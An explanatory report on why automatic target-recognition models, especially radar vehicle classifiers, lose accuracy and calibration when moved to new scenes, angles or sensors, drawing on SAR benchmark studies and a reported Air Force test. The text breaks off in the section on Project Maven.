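# Moving Target-Recognition Models to New Theaters: How They Fail and How a System Could Tell

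## Target recognition and what changes when a model is moved

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects of interest in sensor data, such as drone video, satellite photographs or radar images, and identifies their type. Most current systems learn from labelled examples collected in particular places and seasons, with particular sensor settings. Suppose an army trains a vehicle recognizer on drone images of a desert range, where tanks, trucks and personnel carriers stand on pale sand and cast hard shadows. On new images from the same range, the recognizer identifies 95% of vehicles correctly. The army then takes it to another theater (the region in which a military operation takes place), where snow covers the ground, the light is flat and some vehicles are of types that never appeared on the range. The software is the same, but the 95% figure no longer applies. Accuracy might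 drop slightly or collapse, and the army can't predict which from the range results.

### From image to label

Target recognition combines detection, which locates possible targets in a large scene, and classification, which names the type of each one. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground from a moving platform, by day or night and through cloud. The survey traces the classical design to a 1993 system from Lincoln Laboratory, an American defense research center. In this design, detection begins with a fast prescreening pass that discards ground that plainly holds no target, followed by a discrimination step that rejects natural clutter among the remaining candidates. A classifier then names what is left. After a move, either task can fail without the other. If prescreening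 discards a white vehicle on white ground, the vehicle never reaches the classifier, so it gets no confidence score that could reveal the miss.

How specific the labels are also matters. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, observes in *Sensing the Threat* that an analyst often needs to know only whether an object is a tank or a truck, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90.

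To train a classifier, developers feed a neural network many images with their correct labels. For each image the network computes one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the number for the correct class rises. In use, the class with the largest number becomes the label, and that number serves as the model's confidence. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for tank, truck and carrier give about 84%, 11% and 4%. These percentages depend only on the differences between the logits, so −6, −8 and −9 give the same result. An image with weak evidence for every class can therefore get the same confidence as a clear one. Since the numbers must sum to 1 over the classes in the training set, the model also cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

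According to Zhou and colleagues, radar researchers working on ATR began in the 1970s with the physics of echoes and the statistics of clutter, turned to hand-designed features in the 1990s, and moved to deep learning in the 2010s. Pierson describes the algorithms of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle and sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department launched in 2017, applied deep learning to drone video. Pierson now considers the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption, but also warns that models trained on fixed datasets can go out of date quickly when adversaries change their equipment.

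### Three ways the data can change

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The training data come from a joint distribution p_train(x, y), which gives how often each combination of image and label occurs. The images met in use come from another, p_deploy(x, y). A distribution shift is any difference between the two. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that if the two may differ without limit, accuracy after the move can be arbitrarily poor and learning from the training set is pointless. Any assurance has to rest on something that stays fixed, and the joint distribution splits into factors in two ways that help to say what:

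p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

**Changed inputs, p(x).** The images look different, but the right label for any given image stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, snow under a tank changes the image, but the object is still a tank. Castro and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model that outlines brain tumours is developed on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. A model can fail even though the correct rule has not changed, because training fits the rule only where there are training images. Many rules that differ outside that region fit the training data equally well, and Castro and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation missing from the training set.

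**Changed class frequencies, p(y).** Each class looks as it did, but some classes are now more common and others rarer. Take an invented tank alarm that catches 90% of tanks and wrongly fires on 5% of other vehicles. On a range where half the vehicles are tanks, about 95% of its alarms are right. On a supply road where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, 1,000 vehicles produce 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 15% are right. The same thing happens in medicine when developers build a study set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people and a clinic then uses the model for general screening, where few people are sick. If the new frequencies are known, Bayes' rule supplies a correction, which multiplies each class probability by a ratio and rescales the results to sum to 1:

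p_deploy(y|x) ∝ p_train(y|x) · p_deploy(y) / p_train(y)

A hospital can take the new frequencies from an epidemiological study, but an army seldom has comparable data on the other side's vehicles.

**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the same image now calls for a different label. A recognizer that sorts vehicles into civilian and military may learn in one theater that a certain type of pickup truck is civilian. In another theater, an armed group drives the same type of truck, so the civilian label is wrong even though the image is identical. In medicine, two health centers may use different grading scales and so give the same scan different grades. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy without explicit assumptions about how the labeling changed. People may have to relabel part of the data.

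A real move usually mixes these shifts. In the brain-scan example, the research patients were also older than the clinic's patients, which changes both how the brains look and how common each tumour type is. A repair for one shift can be useless against another, so knowing that something has shifted is not enough to choose a repair. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), methods that compensate well for a change in scan acquisition fail when the frequency of disease has changed.

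### Shifts of nature and shifts made by an opponent

Changes in place, season and sensor are natural shifts, which leave p_deploy, in the notation above, independent of the model. An opponent who watches the system causes an adversarial shift, which makes p_deploy a function of the model's errors. Crews notice which vehicles draw fire and which do not, and alter their vehicles accordingly.

An opponent can change all three factors. Paint and netting change p(x). Hiding tanks in barns changes p(y) among the vehicles in view. Plywood decoys change p(y|x), because an image that looks like a tank is now often an image of a decoy. Zhou and colleagues also mention electronic jamming and adversarial perturbations, which are small alterations to the input that an attacker computes to change the model's output.

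Whether a shift is natural or adversarial affects how well a test predicts later performance. A trial in last winter's snow is fair evidence about next winter's, but a trial against last winter's decoys becomes less informative once the opponent learns which decoys failed. Average accuracy is a sensible measure when conditions vary naturally, but it overstates performance when an enemy chooses the cases. The line between the two kinds of shift is not always sharp. Crews whitewashed vehicles in winter to hide from human observers long before neural networks existed, but a shift counts as adversarial here when it is a response to the recognition system.

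### Shortcuts, and why a random split hides them

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the object itself. If the desert range kept its tanks on churned sand and its trucks on a paved road, a model could tell them apart by the ground alone. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. Networks that recognized cows on grass failed on cows in unusual places such as a beach. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

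The surroundings in a radar image can be a strong cue to the vehicle's type. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained and tested a network on radar images of 40 vehicle types with the vehicle blanked out, and it still reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 2.5% by chance. This measures how much information the surroundings contain about the vehicle's type, which is not quite the same as how much a network relies on them when the vehicle is visible.

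Shortcuts explain how a change that ought to be harmless can cause errors. A model that recognizes tanks by the ground around them would fail when snow replaces sand, while one that relies on a tank's shape would still work because the shape hasn't changed.

Developers usually shuffle one collection of images, train on most of it and test on the rest. This test cannot show which of the two rules a model has learned. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When they moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels all separate the two classes in the original collection,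 so a network that uses any of them can get a perfect score on a test drawn from that collection.

A random split estimates accuracy under p_train. Adding test images makes that estimate more precise, but it doesn't show how accurate the model will be after it is moved. Shaya points out that radar collections have a further weakness, because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, and a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on held-out images from its training scenes and 22.8% on new scenes. Developers have to hold out whole places, dates, sensors or hospitals to expose a shift.

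### Confidence and calibration

Once a system is in use, its images arrive without correct answers attached, so its users can rarely measure accuracy directly. They do have the confidence scores. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with ŷ for the predicted label and p̂ for its confidence, perfect calibration means

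P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The common measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here are 100 invented predictions from a recognizer with ten vehicle types:

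| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.120 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.145. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model's confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 70%. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin, and the absolute value in the formula stops this from cancelling the overconfidence elsewhere.

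Now suppose that over snow the confidences stay the same but only 24 of the 60 predictions in the top bin are right. That bin's gap grows to 0.50 and the ECE to 0.325. Overall accuracy falls from 61% to 43%, but average confidence is still 73.5%, so a user who estimated accuracy from average confidence would not notice the drop. The error tends to be in the same direction with real systems. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) contains a theoretical analysis in which estimates of this type tend to overstate a detector's performance under shift.

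Some of the overconfidence is present before a model is moved. Guo and colleagues found that large modern networks were more accurate than older, smaller ones but much more overconfident. They attribute this to training, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data, which lowers the network's confidence without changing its labels. The method assumes that the held-out data and the later data come from the same distribution, and a change of theater breaks that assumption.

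Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of such remedies on realistic shifts covered here, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with changes of scanner, geography, population and image type. For single models, adding a small number of unrelated pictures (photographs of textures) to the calibration data was the most effective remedy. Improving calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data, so a developer may have to choose which kind of data the scores should be trustworthy on. Classifiers adapted from foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) had lower calibration error on both kinds of data than classifiers trained from scratch.

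Roschewitz and colleagues note that ECE depends on the choice of bins and is unreliable on small test sets. Well-calibrated scores can also be unhelpful. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every image and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores cannot help decide which answers to withhold.

### An unfamiliar setting and an unfamiliar object

An image can be "out-of-distribution" because the setting is new, as when a known tank appears on snow, or because the object is new, as when a vehicle type missing from the training set is parked on the familiar desert range. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, call the first covariate shift and the second semantic shift. They treat the two as separate axes and argue that standard large-scale tests had mixed them up.

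Unfamiliar settings and unfamiliar objects call for different responses. A model may still label a familiar object correctly in an unfamiliar setting, so a system that rejects every snowy image discards correct labels. If the object belongs to a class the model wasn't trained on, every available label is wrong, however clear the image. A new class is an extreme case of changed class frequencies, in which p_train(y) is zero. The correction given earlier fails here because it divides by p_train(y).

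A detector built to notice changes of style can miss new classes, and vice versa. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) assembled 31,807 photographs from 637 classes absent from the standard ImageNet training set, and matched that set's style as closely as they could. They tested nine detection methods on 13 network designs. The newer methods reacted more strongly to changes of style than to new classes, and on new classes they barely improved on softmax confidence. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the predicted label unchanged but lowered the photograph's familiarity ranking by almost 40% under two of the methods. These results on photographs suggest that a detector that raises an alarm over snow may be reacting to the snow, and that the absence of an alarm over sand is weak evidence that every vehicle there is a known type.

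Unknown objects are harder to detect when the setting changes too, as it would in the army's new theater. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied strong artificial noise, blur, weather and similar corruptions to photographs of both known and unknown objects, then measured how well existing detectors separated them. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random unknown object as less familiar than a random known one; guessing would score 50%. The AUROC for softmax confidence fell from 86.9% on clean photographs to 72.8% on corrupted ones. For a method that measures an image's distance from the training data in one layer of the network, it fell from 80.6% to 26.3%, so on corrupted photographs the method usually ranked the unknown object as more familiar than the known one.

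## Radar recognition of vehicles in new scenes and at new angles

Radar experiments provide some of the most controlled measurements of how much accuracy a recognition model loses when conditions change. Researchers can park the same vehicles in several places, fly one sensor past them at chosen angles, train a network on images from some of those conditions and test it on images from the others. The vehicle types stay the same, so unknown objects can't explain a loss of accuracy. Each image in the tests below is a small cutout that already contains one vehicle, so the tests measure classification, not detection.

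### How a radar image forms

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends radio pulses sideways as it flies and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. If each pulse spans a range of frequencies B, the radar can separate objects whose distances differ by at least about c/2B, where c is the speed of light. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a drone radar with a B of 1,200 MHz, which can separate objects whose distances differ by about 12.5 cm. To separate objects along the flight path, software combines echoes from many positions as if one long antenna had received them. The drone flew at 10 meters per second and sent about 125 pulses a second, or one every 8 cm.

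The brightness of a pixel shows how strongly a patch of ground reflects the pulse back. Metal corners and edges appear as bright points, while a smooth panel that reflects the pulse elsewhere stays dark. A single patch holds many small reflectors whose waves partly add and partly cancel, which gives the image a grain called speckle. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SARATR-X-v2*, write the measured value of pixel i as

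xᵢ = sᵢ · nᵢ

where s is the reflection without noise and n is a random factor that averages 1. The speckle pattern differs from one acquisition to the next, so a network that memorizes it learns nothing useful about the vehicle.

The depression angle δ is the angle of the radar's line of sight below the horizontal. It controls two effects, shadow and layover, that have no close equivalent in an ordinary photograph taken from above. A vehicle of height h blocks the pulse and leaves a dark shadow on its far side, with length h/tan(δ) on flat ground. Layover occurs because the radar places echoes by distance. The top of a tree is closer to the radar than its base, so for a tree of height h the top appears shifted towards the radar by h·tan(δ) and can overlap a vehicle in the image that is parked in front of the tree.

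| Depression angle | Shadow of a vehicle 2 m high | Shift of the top of a 10 m tree |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7.5 m | 2.7 m |
| 30° | 3.5 m | 5.8 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 60° | 1.2 m | 17.3 m |

Azimuth, the direction from which the radar images the vehicle, also matters. Zhou and colleagues note that even small changes in either angle can change which parts of a vehicle give the strongest echoes. The area around the vehicle and its shadow also produces echoes, which radar engineers call clutter. Grass, gravel and buildings each produce clutter with its own brightness and texture.

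### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of images from a 1990s US military research program, has been the main test of radar vehicle recognition for about three decades. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists its ten vehicle types as four armored personnel carriers, two tanks, a rocket launcher, an air defense unit, a truck and a bulldozer. The radar imaged them from all sides at a resolution of about 30 cm. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and is tested on images at 15°. Deep networks now score about 99%.

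Liu and colleagues report that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, which they consider too easy. Its vehicles stand on grass in the center of each image, and most of the public images come from one location. Their replacement, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses, trucks and a few special vehicles. A drone imaged them in five scenes (a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil) at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Its radar used two frequency bands, X at 9.6 GHz and Ku at 14.6 GHz, and four polarizations, which are combinations of the orientations of the waves sent and received. Shaya points out that the published total of 194,324 images includes each image in two coordinate systems, so there are 97,375 distinct images.

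The collection is still less demanding than a real change of theater. Most flights were at night, in light wind and without rain or snow, and the same type of drone radar made all the images. The team left out some vehicles that were too well hidden to label, and nobody was trying to deceive the sensor.

### Changing one condition at a time

Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers on ATRNet-STAR. Their standard test splits the images at random, and five other tests each leave one condition out of training. The table gives the best result of any network on each test.

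| Test | Training images | Test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random 70% of all images | Remaining 30% | 96.4% |
| New scene | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 33.6% |
| New depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 43.1% |
| New azimuth | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 29.0% |
| New band | X | Ku | 89.2% |
| New polarization | One polarization | The other three | 84.6% |

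These results come from four different networks. SARATR-X, a radar foundation model, was best on the standard, band and polarization tests but scored 19.5% in new scenes. HDANet scored 33.6% in new scenes and 89.1% on the standard test. Choosing the network with the best standard score would therefore have given a developer one that was weak in new scenes.

Part of the 63-point gap between the standard and new-scene results comes from the amount of training data, since the standard test had 68,091 training images and the new-scene test had 19,584. On another random split, with 50 vehicle types and 18,071 training images, the best network scored 85.2%, so the gap at similar training sizes is closer to 50 points.

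A change of band hurts recognition much less, probably because the viewing geometry stays the same. The frequency rises by half, but the radar is in the same position relative to the vehicle, so the shadow falls in the same place and the same corners face the sensor. The ground under the vehicle is also the same. Liu and colleagues found that imaging angle affects a vehicle's appearance more than band or polarization does. A new scene, by contrast, brings buildings and trees that can block the pulse or add their own echoes to the vehicle's.

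The design of the band test also makes the test easier. The sandstone scene has 15,360 images, which is exactly 40 vehicles × 4 depression angles × 12 azimuths × 4 polarizations × 2 bands. Each Ku-band test image from that scene therefore has an X-band training image showing the same vehicle on the same ground from the same direction, so a network could do well by recognizing the ground. The 89.2% result is good evidence about changing sensors at a familiar site, but weaker evidence about using a new sensor at a new site.

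### How much of the score comes from the background

Shaya's experiment with the vehicle blanked out was one of three controls, all using ConvNeXt, a modern image network. This background-only control covered the vehicle with a blank square, while the target-only control blanked everything outside the square. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a collection, so it could not reveal how big the vehicle was. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR sit off-center, and the square's position might have revealed the vehicle's type, so a third control showed the network only that position. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

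| Test | Full image | Background only | Target only | Mask position only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | Not needed | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out images of the training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% on MSTAR comes from a frame of ground only 16 pixels wide around the edge of the image. A smaller blank square, which left much more ground visible, gave almost the same result, 74.9%. The information about the vehicle's type is therefore spread through the clutter, not only in the ground next to the vehicle. The position of the square explains very little of these results.

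Grass can reveal a tank because of how the program collected the images. According to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), all the MSTAR images of a vehicle type often share one background. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks use this. They divided each image into clutter (c), vehicle (v) and shadow (s), and calculated each region's Shapley value. This is the region's average contribution to the network's score for the correct type, over every order in which one could add the regions to a blank image. If f is the score with only the listed regions visible, the value for clutter is

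φ(c) = ⅓[f(c) − f(∅)] + ⅙[f(c,v) − f(v)] + ⅙[f(c,s) − f(s)] + ⅓[f(c,v,s) − f(v,s)]

Across eight networks, clutter supplied 27% to 50% of the total contribution, and in four of them it contributed more than the vehicle did. One cue was the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground, which differed between vehicle types but was similar in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues evened out this ratio, the share of clutter fell, but networks with many parameters still used the texture of the ground.

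Networks also seem to rely on the ground even when the vehicle is visible. In an experiment that Shaya cites, Belloni and colleagues trained a network on full MSTAR images and removed the clutter only at test time. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. The blanking itself may have caused some of that fall, because the network had never seen a blanked image. But the target-only score of 98.5% shows that the vehicle and its immediate surroundings contain enough information for a network trained to use them.

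The background becomes harmful in new scenes. Removing it raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, with gains in the city, the factory and the woodland. Liu and colleagues had suspected interference from the background, and this control confirms that it causes some of the loss, but not most of it. Even with the background removed, accuracy fell from 94.7% on familiar scenes to 30.8% on new ones.

Several things could account for the remainder, and the experiment does not separate them. About two-thirds of a typical target-only image is ground and shadow, because the square is 80 pixels wide while the median box around a vehicle measures 45 by 45. Buildings and trees also alter the echoes from the vehicle itself. The training scenes offer little variety, with only 48 distinct views of each vehicle on sandstone (12 azimuths at each of 4 depression angles). HDANet, whose training includes the extra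 task of outlining the vehicle, scored 27.6% in woodland, against 2.7% for SARATR-X. This fits the view that separating vehicle from ground helps.

### Near-duplicates in the random split

The 63.3% background result on ATRNet-STAR needs a further check because the official standard split that the study used is random. Shaya avoided making new random splits because neighboring angles produce near-duplicate images.

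Polarization and radar band, like azimuth, produce near-duplicates. Almost every view exists in four polarizations, and outside the city in two bands as well, so a city image has three companions showing the same vehicle in the same spot from the same direction, and an image from another scene has seven. If each image has a 70% chance of going into the training set, the chance that all three companions of a city test image stay out is 0.3³, or 2.7%. About 97% of city test images then have a companion in training, as do practically all test images from other scenes. Shaya limited training to 28,800 images, about 30% of the collection. If that selection was random, the shares fall to roughly 65% in the city and 91% elsewhere.

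The split therefore very probably inflates the 63.3%. A network can reach that score partly by recognizing a patch of ground it has already seen from the same direction, without learning any broader link between terrain and vehicle type. The 75.6% for held-out images of the training scenes has the same weakness. Shaya did not run a test that kept every version of a view, and its neighboring azimuths, on one side of the split, which would show how large the effect is.

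The other background results are more reliable. MSTAR's standard test separates its images by depression angle, so its 73.3% does not depend on a random split, although the training and test images share similar ground. The new-scene test uses different scenes for training and testing, so near-duplicates cannot explain why removing the background helped there. Near-duplicates do inflate the full-image scores on the standard test, including the 96.4% that a developer would most likely quote.

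### Radar foundation models

One possible remedy is to pretrain on much more radar imagery. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) pretrained a foundation model on 180,000 unlabelled radar images of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other targets. The model receives images with parts hidden and learns to predict features of those parts, such as edges at several scales. Developers then use labelled examples to adapt the model to a task.

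SARATR-X did not solve the problem of new scenes. It scored 19.5% in the original benchmark and 16.8% in Shaya's experiments. Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, tried five ways of adapting it at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and the best scored 21.6%. SARATR-X also got more information from the background than ConvNeXt did. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on the standard ATRNet-STAR test, 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt, although the two networks' full-image scores were almost equal. Shaya suggests that predicting hidden parts of radar images may teach a network a lot about terrain, but did not test this and used only one training recipe for each network.

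Later models did much better, partly because their training included images of the test scenes. Inkawhich took DINOv2, a foundation model trained on photographs, and continued its pretraining on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other collections. A second version was also trained on the 68,091 images in ATRNet-STAR's standard training set, again without labels. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026) uses a similar approach with 367,285 radar images, including the same 68,091, and adds a training step that keeps the network's representation of each image patch stable under speckle and changes in brightness. The table gives each model's best score after adaptation.

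| Change | Best in the 2025 benchmark | Air Force model, no ATRNet-STAR images in pretraining | Air Force model, with unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images | *XuanJian-DINOSAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 33.6% | 27.1% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Depression angle | 43.1% | 46.7% | 63.8% | 71.3% |
| Azimuth | 29.0% | 36.6% | 66.0% | 77.2% |
| Band | 89.2% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Polarization | 84.6% | 90.5% | 95.5% | 96.6% |

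The Air Force figures are accuracies averaged over vehicle types, so small differences between columns mean little, but the difference between the two Air Force models is large. The standard training set is a random 70% of the whole collection, so it includes roughly 70% of the images in the new-scene test, or about 54,000. The second Air Force model and *XuanJian-DINOSAR* had therefore been trained on most of the test images, though without their labels.

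An army could do something similar by flying over the new theater, collecting unlabelled images and adapting the model before relying on it. This seems worthwhile, since adaptation raised accuracy in new scenes by 20 points, but more than half the answers were still wrong. The 27.1% figure is a better guide to accuracy on the first day in a new place, and it is below the best result of the 2025 benchmark. The change of scene also remains the largest source of error in *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, where accuracy was 49% in the factory and the city and 35% in woodland.

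### Gaps in viewing angle

A radar operator often cannot choose the viewing angle. Terrain, air defenses or a satellite's orbit may force the operator to use one that the training data don't cover. To measure the effect, Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles and tested them at the angles left out. Each network trained on 230 images per vehicle type regardless of the number of angles, so adding an angle didn't add data.

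Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Training on more angles did not help. At a gap of 15°, networks trained on one, two and three angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. Adding a distant angle sometimes lowered accuracy, because it took up part of the fixed number of training images. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% when tested at 45°, but one trained at both 15° and 30° scored 63.9%. With more images at every angle, the extra angles might have helped.

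Individual results varied widely around the averages, from 36.7% to 72.5% at a gap of 15°. Networks trained at 30° and tested at 45°, or the reverse, scored 71% to 72%, but none exceeded 41.6% at 60°. The geometry in the first table may explain this. The shadow shrinks most between 15° and 30°, and layover grows most between 45° and 60°, so the step between 30° and 45° is the mildest. Shaya also suspects shadow, layover and changes in the strongest reflectors, but did not test them separately.

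Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on held-out images at that angle. Some of the drop to 57% probably comes from losing the near-duplicates described above, since images at a new depression angle have no exact match in the training set. That loss does not explain the further drop from 57% to 26%. All of these tests used the same scenes for training and testing, so accuracy could fall further if both angle and scene changed.

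### Vehicles missing from part of the library

A working recognition system compares radar images with a reference library, which is rarely complete. An army may have images of its own trucks from every angle but only a few shallow-angle images of an opponent's new vehicle. Shaya simulated this by training networks on images of thirty vehicle types at two depression angles, A and B, and of ten other types only at A. All the tests used images at B, and the groups were rotated so that each type lacked training images at B once.

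| A → B | Accuracy on missing types when no type has images at B | Accuracy on missing types when the other 30 do | Accuracy on the 30 library types | Images of missing types named as library types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

Completing the library for most vehicle types made the model worse at recognizing the others. In the last row, accuracy on the missing types fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and in about 98% of the errors the model chose one of the 30 library types. If the errors had been spread evenly over the other 39 types, that figure would have been 77%. The model probably learned to treat the look of angle B as evidence for the library types and against the missing ones, because every training image at that angle showed a library type.

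A user would have trouble noticing this because the network does well at B on most vehicles and outputs the name of a real vehicle in the library. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the published results include only the labels, not the confidence scores, so lower confidence might have exposed some of them.

Shaya proposes a rule that doesn't depend on confidence. The radar's depression angle is known for every image, so the system can calculate a gap for each vehicle type k,

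gap(k) = min |θ − a|, over all angles a at which the library holds images of type k

where θ is the angle of the new image. When the gap is large, the system passes the image to an analyst. The rule needs no change to the network, and the angle results give a rough idea of what "large" means: average accuracy was 18 points lower at a gap of 30° than at 15°, and another 13 points lower at 45°. The data come in steps of 15°, so they can't show whether a gap of 5° or 10° is safe. Shaya did not test the rule or count how many images it would send to analysts.

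The system has to check the gap for every vehicle type that could plausibly be present, including those the network did not name. Suppose the library holds a truck at 60° but a bus only at 15°, and the radar images a bus at 60°. If the network answers "truck" and the system checks only the truck, the gap is zero and the system accepts the wrong answer. Checking only the named type would have missed 89.5% of the images of missing types in the last row of the table. But if the system checks every plausible type and the library lacks one of them at some angle, every image at that angle goes to an analyst, unless there is other evidence that the vehicle is not in the area. An incomplete library could quickly give the analysts more work than they can handle.

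The rule also can't detect a change of scene. In the new-scene test, the training set included every vehicle type at all four depression angles, so every gap was zero, yet the network misidentified 77% of the images.

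## US military recognition systems outside the conditions they were trained on

The radar experiments come with published images and a separate result for each changed condition. Public evidence about the recognition systems that the US military uses is much more limited. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) notes that Project Maven, the most famous of these systems, has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and has a classified budget. The public accuracy figures come from officials' remarks or press reports. Those cited below come with neither a test set nor a definition of a correct answer, so they are not measurements like the radar results.

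### The Air Force test

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which the news site Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first worked with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then with data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. These figures come from his spoken remarks, not from a published test result.

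The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, though Defense One called the change a subtle tweak. In a photograph, an upright surface of height h appears with a height proportional to h·cos(δ), where δ is the camera's angle below the horizontal. The side of a missile launcher keeps 87% of its height at 30° but only 17% at 80°, where the camera sees mostly the roof. In Shaya's radar tests, a 45° gap in viewing angle lowered average accuracy to 26%, with the same sensor and scenes. A change of angle alone could therefore explain a loss as large as Simpson's, but we can't separate its effect from those of the other two changes based on the remark.

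Simpson's 90% figure could be the program's average confidence or the share of its answers that it was confident about. If it was the average, it exceeded accuracy by 65 percentage points, and the expected calibration error was at least 0.65, because that error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. If it was the share, at most 25 of every 90 confident answers were right, or 28%. Either way, an operator who relied on high confidence would have accepted many wrong answers.

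Simpson did not give the number of images or the program's accuracy under the original conditions. It is also unclear what counted as an error. If the program had to find the missiles in a larger scene, 25% accuracy could mean it missed three-quarters of them, or that three-quarters of its detections were false.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whom Defense One cited, says AI in general is "brittle" for the same reason, because it is trained on too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. The military has plenty of overhead imagery of some targets but very little from other angles, and it often can't simply collect the missing images. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images generated from real ones.

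In 2026 Air Force Times described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test with a changed sensor and view, which is not an estimate of accuracy in combat.

### Project Maven's reported accuracy

Project Maven began with software that finds people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. The footage came from drones over the Middle East. Allen (2017) reported that people labeled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets. The team hoped to reach a million within weeks, because the software had to work at different altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and numbers of objects in view.

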